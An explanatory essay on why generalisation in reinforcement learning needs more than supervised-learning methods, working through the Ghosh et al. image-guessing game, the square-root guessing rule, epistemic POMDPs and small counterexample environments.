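# Why generalisation in reinforcement learning needs more than the methods of supervised learning

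## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and what generalisation means in each

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to do well on cases it did not meet during training. The best-developed theory of generalisation concerns supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict answers from examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

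In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued that the methods that make a predictor generalise are not enough to make an agent generalise, and that choosing a sequence of actions requires methods of its own. Assessing this claim requires fairly exact definitions of supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

### Learning from labelled examples

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to pick out the good mangoes at a market. Each mango has a colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and a softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so it can be plotted as a point in a square. The shopper has already eaten some mangoes, and their points are labelled good or not good. The task is to mark out the part of the square where the good mangoes lie, perhaps with a straight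 line.

The mangoes already eaten are the training set. In general, a training set consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. A predictor $f$ gives an answer for any input, and a loss function measures how bad that answer is, given the label. For mangoes, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

What the shopper cares about is the average loss over all the mangoes the stall might ever sell. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call this the risk, $R[f]$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all the mangoes. The average loss on the training set, the empirical risk, is easy to compute:

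$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from some family of predictors. The family must be limited, because infinitely many classifiers fit any finite dataset perfectly and disagree everywhere else. For example, a classifier that labels as good only the mangoes the shopper has already eaten and enjoyed makes no mistakes on the training set, but it labels every new mango bad.

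The difference between the two averages is the generalisation gap. Hardt and Recht introduce it through an identity that they admit is a tautology:

$$R[f] = R_S[f] + \big(R[f] - R_S[f]\big).$$

The identity is trivial, but it separates a learner's two tasks, which are to reduce the first term and to keep the gap in brackets small. A small gap is not enough on its own. A predictor that gives the same answer to everything does about as badly on new cases as on old ones, so it generalises well but is almost always useless.

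We usually expect good results on the training set to carry over to untasted mangoes because we assume that every example, past or future, comes independently from one fixed distribution. Statisticians call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Hardt and Recht illustrate it with a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from everyone eligible in the United States. For the mango shopper, it means that next week's fruit comes from the same supply as last week's. If the stallholder changes supplier, the shopper's experience may be much less useful.

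If that assumption holds and the family of predictors is not too flexible for the amount of data, then with a large enough training set the empirical risk is, with high probability, close to the true risk for every predictor in the family at once. The predictor that does best on the training set is then close to the best in the family. This is why Foster and Rakhlin (2023) can write, in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, that this kind of learning has, to a first approximation, only one algorithm. Theorists mostly study how well that algorithm does.

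Modern neural networks belong to model families so flexible that the classical guarantees become vacuous, yet they often generalise well after fitting their training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, still lacks a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good performance on new data. Both sides of that debate accept the i.i.d. assumption.

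Supervised learning also takes some things for granted that are easy to overlook, since at a mango stall they hold without anyone arranging them:

- Inputs do not depend on earlier predictions: calling one mango bad has no effect on which mango comes next.
- The learner answers each input once, with no second attempt after a mistake.
- The same data can score every possible answer, and therefore every candidate predictor, because a label fixes the loss of any answer anyone might give.
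- The training target, meaning the label that the predictor should reproduce, comes with the data and stays fixed while the predictor learns.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, treat the influence of predictions on later inputs as a violation of the i.i.d. assumption. Sham Kakade, in a lecture that Chaudhry and Ren wrote up as *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, called the reuse of data the key enabler of generalisation in supervised learning. With a fixed set of labelled photographs such as ImageNet, one can compute the loss of any classifier, including those devised after the photographs were taken.

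### Learning from rewards

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* illustrates reinforcement learning with a mobile phone user. Someone in an unfamiliar place with poor coverage walks about, watching the signal indicator, until the reception is good enough to make a call. Each reading measures the signal where the person is standing, but doesn't show where the best spot is, or even which way to step next. In a supervised version, a teacher would supply a set of sample places with the best spot in each already marked.

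A reinforcement learner gets scores for the actions it takes instead of the correct answers a supervised learner gets, and its actions also determine what data it collects. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a doctor who chooses treatments. The doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but never sees how that patient would have responded to the others. Each treatment should therefore both help now and provide information for later decisions. These aims can conflict, and a learner that settles for the first tolerable action may never find a much better one.

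Barto and Dietterich also ask whether supervised and reinforcement learning differ only in wording. Anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by making the reward high where the loss is low, though there is rarely a reason to. They find no general way to turn a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one.

The phone search involves a single choice, where to stand, but most problems of interest take many steps. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$, the agent sees the environment's state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a maze, for example, the state is the cell the agent is in, an action is a move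 to a neighbouring cell, and the reward comes at the exit.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of steps in it, $H$, is the horizon. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return,

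$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance decides. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a feel for the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. The agent has a mild reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ it would care about nothing beyond the next reward.

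In an MDP, at least one policy that is both deterministic and memoryless achieves the highest expected return of all policies, including those that remember the whole episode or act partly at random. Its action depends only on the current state, and it always takes the same action in that state. Remembering earlier parts of the episode doesn't help if the state contains everything relevant.

Often the agent can't see the full state. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, it instead receives an observation of the state that may be incomplete or noisy. For example, an agent inside the maze might see only what is in front of it. Doors in different places look much the same, and Murphy points out that the same view may call for a different action in each place. A memoryless policy has to treat all those doors alike. A policy that uses the history of the episode can do better, because an agent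 that remembers turning left twice has some idea which door it is facing.

In principle, an agent should use the history to track the probability of each state the environment might be in. It would update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation and choose actions based on them. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable". In practice, agents approximate it, for instance with a neural network that carries a memory from step to step.

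### New states and new environments

"Generalisation" has two meanings in reinforcement learning. An agent may need to handle a new state of a familiar environment, such as a corner of its training maze that it never visited, or a new environment, such as a maze with a different layout. Murphy notes that both matter. Older research mostly concerned the first. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research tested agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, which would count as a plain error in supervised learning.

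Discussing new environments requires a way to describe a whole family of them, usually the contextual MDP, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its state has two parts, $s_t = (c, s'_t)$. The context $c$ stays constant throughout an episode, while $s'_t$ changes from step to step. In the maze, $c$ is the layout and $s'_t$ is the agent's position. Each context gives an MDP with its own dynamics and rewards. Kirk and colleagues apply the same scheme to medicine, with the patient as the context. People respond differently to the same drug, so treating a new patient means generalising to a new context.

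Authors disagree on whether the agent can see the context. Ghosh and colleagues make it a visible part of the state. Murphy defines it as hidden, so every contextual MDP is a kind of POMDP. Kirk and colleagues allow either, depending on the problem. Recent work still uses hidden contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, takes physical properties such as gravity and friction as the context and gives the agent only its observations. The choice matters because an agent that sees the context and everything else about the state faces an ordinary MDP, in which, by the result above, an optimal policy needs no memory.

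The agent then trains on a limited set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and is tested on contexts outside that set or drawn from the full family. In games, the contexts are levels. Zero-shot generalisation means performance on unseen contexts without further training on them. The agent can still adapt within an episode, because Kirk and colleagues define the policy as one that may use the whole history. For example, it can spend its first steps in a new maze finding out what sort of maze it is and then act accordingly.

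The generalisation gap carries over with its sign reversed, since an agent tries to make reward large where a predictor tries to make loss small:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

Here $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ are the expected returns on the training and test contexts. As in supervised learning, a small gap does not imply good performance. An agent that acts at random will probably have a gap near zero, so Kirk and colleagues would look at test return first and the gap second.

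The direct counterpart of empirical risk minimisation is to choose the policy with the highest return on the training contexts. A level now corresponds to a single mango in the earlier example. If the training levels are a random sample from the same distribution as the test levels, the i.i.d. assumption holds for levels, and one might expect the supervised argument to apply unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues make their claim about this favourable case, so it does not depend on a shift between training and test.

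Many of the experiments on this question use *Procgen Benchmark*, a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in December 2019. A program generates a nearly unlimited number of levels for each game. In the easy setting, an agent commonly trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and is tested on levels drawn from the full range. The hard setting has 500 training levels and 200 million steps. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) rescale the return in each game so that scores nearly always fall between 0 and 1 and can be averaged across games.

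The easy setting averages 125,000 steps per level. An agent therefore gets a lot of experience on each training level but sees only a small sample of levels, and the number of levels, rather than steps, corresponds to $n$ in the supervised formulas.

A side experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows how far apart the two kinds of success can be. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent began every episode at the first level, moved on when it completed a level, and started again when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters then chose the sequence of levels at random, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

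## A guessing game that separates the two problems

Video games differ from labelled pictures in many ways, so a poor test score on Procgen could have many causes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore started from ordinary image classification and changed one thing. At the start of each episode, the agent receives an image and must guess its label. A correct guess earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent must guess again at the same image. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of wrong guesses. If every episode ended after the first guess, the task would be ordinary classification.

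Each image has one correct label and the agent sees the whole image, so the task is a fully observed MDP. Its best policy is deterministic and memoryless, and always names the correct label. An agent would learn this policy from unlimited training images, but with a limited number it will misjudge some new images, and its return on those depends on what it does after its first wrong guess.

### What the trained agent did

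The images came from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, such as T-shirt and coat. Ghosh and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 of them and tested it on the separate test set. They stopped every episode after 20 guesses, so the worst possible return was −20.

The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates, for each action, the return that will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from a replay buffer, which records what the agent saw, what it did and what happened at each past step. Normally the agent fills the buffer by acting, so it may never find out about actions it didn't try. Here the buffer held one copy of every possible step before training began, with all ten guesses for each of the 10,000 training images,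 or 100,000 steps. This gave the agent the outcome of every guess, as labels do for a classifier, so poor exploration could not explain a failure on new images.

The agent failed on some of them, always by naming a wrong label and repeating it until time ran out. On the others, it named the right label at once.

The repetition follows from what a DQN estimates. On a training image, the right guess is worth 0. A wrong guess is worth −1, because the agent loses a point and then, acting as well as possible, names the right label on its next try. Suppose the network gives its highest estimate to "coat" on a new picture of a shirt. The agent guesses "coat", loses a point and sees the same picture again. The same picture produces the same estimates, so it guesses "coat" again. It ends up losing 20 points, whereas the value of −1 for a wrong guess is based on the agent correcting its mistake immediately.

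Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN with two other agents. The first, "uniform after step 1", makes the same first guess as the DQN and, if that fails, picks at random from all ten labels on every later step. The second uses a classifier, trained on the same images and with the same network design, to rank the labels, then guesses them in order. All three agents did equally well on the training images, but the DQN had a lower return than the other two on the test images.

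When the first guess for an image is wrong, repeating it brings a total penalty of 20. Switching to uniform guessing brings a penalty of 1 for the first guess and an average of 7.8 over the 19 remaining tries, or about 8.8 in all. With elimination, the penalty is never more than 9, and it would average 5 even if the agent tried the other nine labels in random order. Once the DQN had settled on one guess per image, it would therefore do worse on average than if it switched to uniform guessing after a wrong first guess, unless it made no errors.

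The comparison with "uniform after step 1" is the cleaner of the two, because both agents make the same first guess and differ only after a failure. The elimination agent has its own classifier, so part of its advantage could come from better first guesses. The experimenters wrote both alternatives by hand, so the experiment shows that better policies existed, but not how an agent might learn one.

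It also shows why training scores didn't help in choosing between the three. An agent that has mastered its training images gets the first guess right, so its rule for the second guess has no effect on its training return.

### The best way to guess

Suppose that, given the training data, a new image has label $i$ with probability $p_i$. The image has one right label, but the training data don't determine which, so these probabilities express a lack of knowledge. The best way to guess depends on how many guesses the agent gets and whether it can remember them.

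With a single guess, an agent that names label $i$ with probability $q_i$ is right with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This is a weighted average of the $p_i$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The agent reaches that maximum by always naming the most likely label, as an ordinary classifier does.

With repeated guesses and a memory, the agent should never name a label twice, since the first attempt would have ended the episode if the label were right. It only has to choose an order. If label $i$ comes in place $k_i$, the expected number of wrong guesses is

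$$\sum_i p_i\,(k_i - 1).$$

If a less likely label comes before a more likely one, swapping them lowers this sum by the difference between their probabilities times the distance between their positions. The best order therefore runs from the most likely label to the least likely. Discounting doesn't change this order. The same rule appears in information theory, in the study of "guesswork", the number of questions of the form "Is it $x$?" needed to find a secret. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) gives this order as the optimal strategy for an adversary who can keep track of earlier guesses.

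The answer for an agent without a memory is less obvious. It sees the same image every time, so it must draw each guess from the same probabilities $q_i$. If the right label is $i$, it needs $1/q_i$ guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. Averaged over the labels, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$W(q) = \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{1}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1.$$

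If the agent almost never tries some label, $q_i$ is close to 0 and that label's term becomes very large. The DQN is the extreme case, with $q_i = 0$ for every label except one.

To find the minimum, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one label to another. Adding to $q_i$ reduces the cost at a rate of $p_i/q_i^2$. At the best policy this rate must be the same for all labels, or the agent could still gain by moving a little more. So $q_i^2$ is proportional to $p_i$, which gives

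$$q_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}, \qquad W_{\min} = \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}\Big)^2 - 1.$$

Ghosh and colleagues derive this square-root rule for the case without discounting. The same formula appeared earlier in information theory, where *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits it to Sundaresan for a guesser whose guesses are independent of one another. According to *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), researchers study random guessing because some guessers have limited memory and others work in groups without coordinating. Several people trying passwords on one account without sharing a list would be such a group.

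A memoryless policy that guesses each label as often as it is likely to be right does no better than uniform guessing, though most people would probably expect it to be the best. Setting $q_i = p_i$ makes every fraction in the formula equal to 1, so with $d$ possible labels the agent makes $d - 1$ wrong guesses on average, the same as if it guessed uniformly. Schneier (2010), in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, quoted an analysis which similarly concluded that screening people in proportion to their prior probability of being a threat is no more efficient than screening at random, because it wastes effort on checking the same innocent people repeatedly. The analysis recommends square-root sampling there too.

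### An example with three labels

For example, an image could be a shirt with probability 36/49, a coat with probability 9/49 or a dress with probability 4/49. The square roots of these probabilities are 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, which add up to 11/7. The square-root rule therefore guesses "shirt" with probability 6/11, "coat" with probability 3/11 and "dress" with probability 2/11. An agent that names the most likely label is wrong on its first guess with probability 13/49.

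| Strategy | Calculation | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, likeliest first | (36 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 49 = 17/49 | 0.35 |
| Likeliest label once, then uniform | 13/49 × (1 + 2) = 39/49 | 0.80 |
| Square-root rule | (11/7)² − 1 = 72/49 | 1.47 |
| In proportion to probability | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Uniform | 3 − 1 | 2 |
| Likeliest label, up to 20 times | 13/49 × 20 = 260/49 | 5.31 |

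In the second row, an agent whose first guess is wrong has made one mistake, and it makes two more on average by guessing uniformly over three labels. Only the last row assumes the 20-guess limit. Applying the limit to the other rows would lower the figure for guessing in proportion to probability from 2 to about 1.82 and change the rest by less than 0.01.

The agent in the last row is right the first time on 73% of such images, yet it does much worse than one that guesses at random. This result depends on the length of the episode. With a limit of up to seven guesses, repeating the most likely label has a slightly lower expected penalty than guessing uniformly. With a limit of eight or more, its expected penalty is higher, and with no limit it is infinite.

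A less accurate classifier can be the better player. The square-root agent's first guess is wrong 53% of the time, against 27% for the agent that always says "shirt", but the square-root agent does far better when the game goes on for 20 guesses. The table also shows that a very small memory can help a lot. An agent that follows "likeliest label once, then uniform" needs to remember only whether it has guessed before, and it makes about half as many mistakes as the best agent with no memory.

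The discount factor $\gamma$ links the two problems. The game is classification again when $\gamma = 0$, because only the first guess matters, and the square-root rule applies when $\gamma = 1$, because every wrong guess counts in full. Between these values, the best strategy changes gradually, following the general formula in Ghosh and colleagues. For the three labels here, a memoryless agent should always guess "shirt" when $\gamma$ is at most 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it should guess "shirt" 62% of the time, "coat" 25% and "dress" 13%. So random guessing helps only if the agent is uncertain and later mistakes matter enough.

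Elimination only needs the probabilities to rank the labels correctly, but the square-root rule needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Suppose an overconfident agent gives the three labels probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% when the true figures are those above. Elimination still averages 0.35 mistakes, because the order is unchanged. The square-root rule now picks "coat" and "dress" so rarely that, with no limit on guesses, it averages about 3.0 mistakes, more than uniform guessing.

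### Would a list of failed guesses be enough?

An obvious objection is that a programmer could simply keep a list of failed guesses and forbid the agent to repeat them. With this list and a good classifier, the agent would play optimally, and nobody would need a new theory of generalisation.

That is true for this game, but the programmer has then supplied the knowledge that a label which failed once will fail again, rather than the agent learning it. Giving the agent a memory would not guarantee that it learned this, because it can work out the label of a training image from the picture alone, ignore the memory and still earn the highest possible return.

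The agent has to practise on images it sometimes gets wrong if it is to learn from failure. One could, for instance, withhold some of the labelled images from the classifier and let the agent play the game on those. Its first guess would then fail about as often as on test images, and eliminating wrong labels would earn a higher return than repeating the same guess. However, the classifier would have fewer images to train on. The agent therefore needs different training data as well as a memory.

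The game is also unusually forgiving, since a wrong guess loses the agent one point and changes nothing else. Eliminating wrong answers is useful only when an agent can recover from its errors. If its first wrong step can drop it into a pit it can't get out of, remembering the mistake doesn't help, and the agent is in the same position as a classifier with a single guess.

Even then, the agent has to recognise an error, which is very easy in the game because the reward of −1 arrives at once and refers to exactly one guess. Ghosh and colleagues describe the same failure in a maze that the agent sees from above. As in the game, nothing is hidden, and a standard algorithm learns to make, at each position, the move it rates most likely to lie on the shortest path. In a new maze, that move may run into a wall. The agent then stays where it is, sees the same picture and makes the same move again.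 It can also get caught in a loop, retracing its old path.

No label marks these moves as wrong, so the agent has to judge them by what it sees next. To notice the wall, it must compare the new picture with the previous one and see that its move failed to change its position. It needs a longer memory to notice a loop, because each step looks normal on its own.

A list of failed actions would be little use here. "Left" may be wrong at one junction but correct at the next, or wrong on the way into a corridor but correct on the way out. An agent that reaches a dead end ten moves after a bad turn can tell that something went wrong, but not which move was the mistake. It needs to revise its view of the maze, as it revised its view of the image when "T-shirt" failed and "coat" became more likely. Ghosh and colleagues put both cases into one framework by treating whatever the training data left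 undecided as a hidden part of the environment.

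## Epistemic POMDPs: how missing knowledge acts like a hidden state

Ghosh and colleagues introduce their framework with a robot zookeeper that feeds otters. After training in several zoos, it must find and enter the otter enclosure in a new one. It can peek through windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure unambiguously.

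In every training zoo, reading the map is better than peeking, because the robot sees the same maps over and over and can learn to read them all correctly. A learner that maximises training return therefore reads the map and never peeks. In a new zoo, the robot will sometimes misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

The map shows where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. A robot that could read any map wouldn't need a memory or the windows. But this robot doesn't know how to read the map, which in practice is as bad as having no map.

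A robot that could tell how sure it was of its map reading would do even better. Suppose it is sure in 80% of new zoos and reads the map correctly in 99% of those, but in only 60% of the rest. Always reading the map then succeeds in 91.2% of new zoos, always peeking in 95%, and reading when sure but peeking otherwise in 98.2%. The robot has no reason to learn this mixed policy in training, because it reads every training map correctly.

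### From training data to a hidden environment

The epistemic POMDP turns this kind of ignorance into a formal part of the problem. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". The construction has four steps:

1. A prior $P(M)$ gives a probability to each environment $M$ that might be the real one. Each $M$ is a complete MDP that covers every zoo, including what every possible map means.
2. Training in a limited set of zoos provides evidence $D$. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, $P(M \mid D)$, which gives more weight to environments that fit the evidence and none to those that contradict it.
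3. At the start of an episode, chance picks one environment from the posterior, and then a starting state in that environment.
4. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends. It sees the state $s_t$ but not which $M$ it is in.

The full state is therefore the pair $(M, s_t)$, of which the agent observes only $s_t$. The hidden part never changes during an episode, and the rest follows the rules of whichever environment chance picked:

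$$T^{\text{po}}\big((M', s') \mid (M, s), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_M(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } M' = M, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad r^{\text{po}}\big((M, s), a\big) = r_M(s, a).$$

This is a partially observed problem even if every $M$ on its own is a fully observed MDP.

The agent can see the level, but it doesn't know which $M$ is the real one. In the image-guessing game, each $M$ is a complete labelling of all possible images that agrees with the training set. The agent sees the whole image, as Ghosh and colleagues stress, but doesn't know which label the real labelling gives it.

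The construction is useful because of Proposition 5.1. If the real environment comes from the prior, then a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, given the training data:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws an environment $M$ from the posterior and then runs an ordinary episode in it, so the average return of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $J_M(\pi)$ over the posterior. If the prior is right, the posterior gives the correct probability that each environment is the real one, so the policy's expected test return is the same average. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP, called the Bayes-optimal policy, therefore has the highest expected test return of all policies.

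The equality concerns an average over what the agent doesn't know, but the real environment stays the same from one episode to the next. Suppose a policy always succeeds in nine of ten equally likely environments and always fails in the tenth. Its expected success rate is 90%, but in the real environment it will either succeed every time or fail every time.

Standard results about POMDPs therefore apply to generalisation. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best memoryless policy generally has to act partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why earlier experimenters got better generalisation from networks with memory and from adding noise during training.

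### The argument and its weak points

The case against ordinary training rests on four premises:

- The training data leave several environments possible.
- The return to expect at test time is an average over those environments.
- Events during an episode carry information about which environment is real.
- Standard algorithms optimise as if there were one known MDP.

One reply to the first premise is to collect more training levels, and Ghosh and colleagues accept that with enough zoos the robot could learn to read any map. They also point out that uncertainty does no harm if one policy is optimal in every environment that is still possible. So the argument applies when data are limited and the possible environments call for different actions.

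The amount of data an agent needs depends partly on the horizon. In the guessing game, an agent that repeats every wrong guess 20 times loses 20 times as much on each image it misjudges as an agent with a single guess. It would therefore have to misjudge a twentieth as many images to have the same average loss.

Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, tested how much an agent gains from tracking its uncertainty with scarce and with plentiful data. They used offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out before the test. Their planner keeps a belief about how the environment works and updates it during the test episode. Trained on samples of 50,000 to 500,000 steps from a million-step record, it outperformed a planner without such a belief on each of three simulated robots.

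Keeping a belief helped only slightly when data was plentiful. On the full record, with equal computation for both planners, it raised the score by 0.1, 1.4 and 3.6 points on the three robots, where 100 is the score of a reference agent that trained by acting.

The averaging premise has a different weakness, because nobody knows the true prior over zoos or mazes. If the prior is wrong, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP may do badly in reality. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) gives an extreme example with two slot-machine arms and a prior that is both wrong and confident. With high probability, the Bayesian agent keeps choosing the worse arm indefinitely, because its estimated uncertainty is too low for it to try the other. This happens even though the agent learns continually, which gives it far more opportunity to correct itself than an agent with a single test episode.

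This objection weakens the claim that we can compute the best policy more than it weakens the criticism of ordinary training. Acting on a single best guess can work badly when several environments are plausible, even if their exact probabilities are unknown. Supervised learning also relies on assumptions about unseen cases, but when all mistakes count equally, a classifier only has to identify the most likely label, whereas an agent may need accurate probabilities, as the square-root rule for guessing showed.

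One can also question whether the average is the right thing to maximise. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, contrast it with the more common approach in offline reinforcement learning, which prepares for the worst environment that fits the data:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_\pi \; \min_{M \text{ possible}} J_M(\pi).$$

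The worst-case objective requires a set of possible environments but not their probabilities. Ni and colleagues maximise the average instead, though they suggest restoring some caution where safety is critical.

Their results also suggest that much depends on a good posterior. Their agent was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets that either came from poor behaviour or covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. They think limits in how they modelled the posterior may explain the weaker results.

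The third premise, that episodes are informative, holds only to a degree, and gathering information can mean giving up reward. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The training data show that one arm pays out half the time but contain nothing about the other. A sufficiently cautious agent always pulls the familiar arm. The Bayesian agent tries the unfamiliar one for a while, then sticks with whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent if the new arm is worse, and clearly more if the new arm is better.

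Suppose ten pulls are enough to judge the new arm. If it never gives a reward, the agent loses 5 rewards on average by trying it. If it gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent gains 40 over the full 100 pulls. In an episode of only ten pulls, the same trial would still risk 5 rewards but could gain only 4. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns.

If an episode gives the agent no information about which environment it is in, memory doesn't help, but uncertainty still affects which policy is best. That policy takes the actions with the highest average return across the possible environments, and these may differ from the best actions in the most likely environment.

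Ghosh and colleagues go too far when they call determinism "inevitable" in any method that models the problem as an MDP, as standard algorithms do. They reason that the optimal policy in an MDP is always deterministic and memoryless, but other policies may be just as good. In the guessing game, for instance, elimination is also optimal on the training images, though training return gives no reason to prefer it.

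Practitioners also rarely use the algorithms in their plain form. They give agents a memory, vary the friction or textures in a simulator, or add noise to actions. Ghosh and colleagues accept that added noise and variation make training partially observed, but not necessarily in the way that the agent's own uncertainty would. A designer can also hold some zoos out of training, see that map reading fails there and choose peeking instead, much as one uses a validation set to choose between classifiers. The premise therefore describes the basic training objective better than it describes training in practice.

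### Small environments in which familiar policies fail

Ghosh and colleagues prove a series of propositions about how badly a policy can do if it ignores this uncertainty, each by constructing a very small environment.

Proposition B.1 is about a policy that is optimal in almost every possible environment and still does worse than acting at random. At each step the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. In the likely environment, which has probability $1 - \epsilon$, switching earns 1. In the unlikely one, it costs $c$. A policy that always switches is optimal with probability $1 - \epsilon$, but its expected reward per step is

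$$(1 - \epsilon) \cdot 1 - \epsilon \cdot c = 1 - (c + 1)\epsilon,$$

which is negative if $c$ is greater than $1/\epsilon - 1$. An agent that picks actions at random switches half as often, so it loses half as much. For example, let the unlikely environment have a probability of 1% and let switching there cost 1,000. Always switching then loses 9.01 per step on average and random action loses about 4.5. Always staying loses nothing.

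Random action does better here only because it takes the dangerous action less often. The example shows that a policy can be right in 99% of possible environments and still do poorly overall if the outcome in the remaining 1% is bad enough.

An agent that can see and remember its rewards does better than any of these. It switches once, then keeps switching if it earns 1 or stays from then on if it loses 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the episode, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 100. Its expected return is $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 89$, compared with 0 for always staying and −901 for always switching.

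In Proposition B.2, the best action is not optimal in any possible environment. There are two equally likely environments and two ways to switch:

| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent that knew its environment would always switch one way or the other, but an agent that doesn't know its environment and has no memory should stay. If a designer found the best policy for each environment and let the agent choose only among the actions those policies take, the agent could never stay.

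The proposition covers only memoryless policies, and in this environment memory reverses the result. An agent that has two steps and can see its rewards can try switch 1, then either repeat it or change to switch 2, depending on the first reward. It loses 0.5 on average at the first step and gains 1 at the second, which is better than staying. For an agent that can see its rewards, staying is best only when there is a single decision to make.

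In longer episodes, the same thing can happen with actions that gather information. A zookeeper that knew where the otters were would never peek through windows, but peeking may be the best action for one that doesn't know.

### Randomness in the right place

The best memoryless policy often has to act partly at random, but adding randomness everywhere does not always fix ordinary training. Proposition B.4 shows how this can fail with entropy regularisation, a common method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of action unpredictable.

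The agent starts at the top of a tree and goes left or right at each level, so after $n$ decisions it reaches one of $2^n$ end points. One end point gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. From any other, the agent returns to the top and tries again. There are two equally likely environments, one with the reward at the far left and the other with it at the far right.

The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps going the same way. In the left half it always goes left, and in the right half it always goes right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Now suppose that at every decision the agent has at least a 10% chance of departing from its preferred action. After the first decision it has $n - 1$ chances to slip, and one slip ruins the attempt. With a slip rate of $\beta$, the probability of success is at most

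$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \beta)^{n-1}.$$

For ten decisions and a 10% slip rate, this is $0.5 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.19. For fifty decisions, it is about 0.003.

| Policy, with ten decisions per attempt | Success per attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Far left first, then far right (needs memory) | 0.5, then 1 | 1.5 |
| Random at the top only | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% slips at every decision | 0.19 | 5.2 |
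| Random at every decision | 0.001 | 1,024 |
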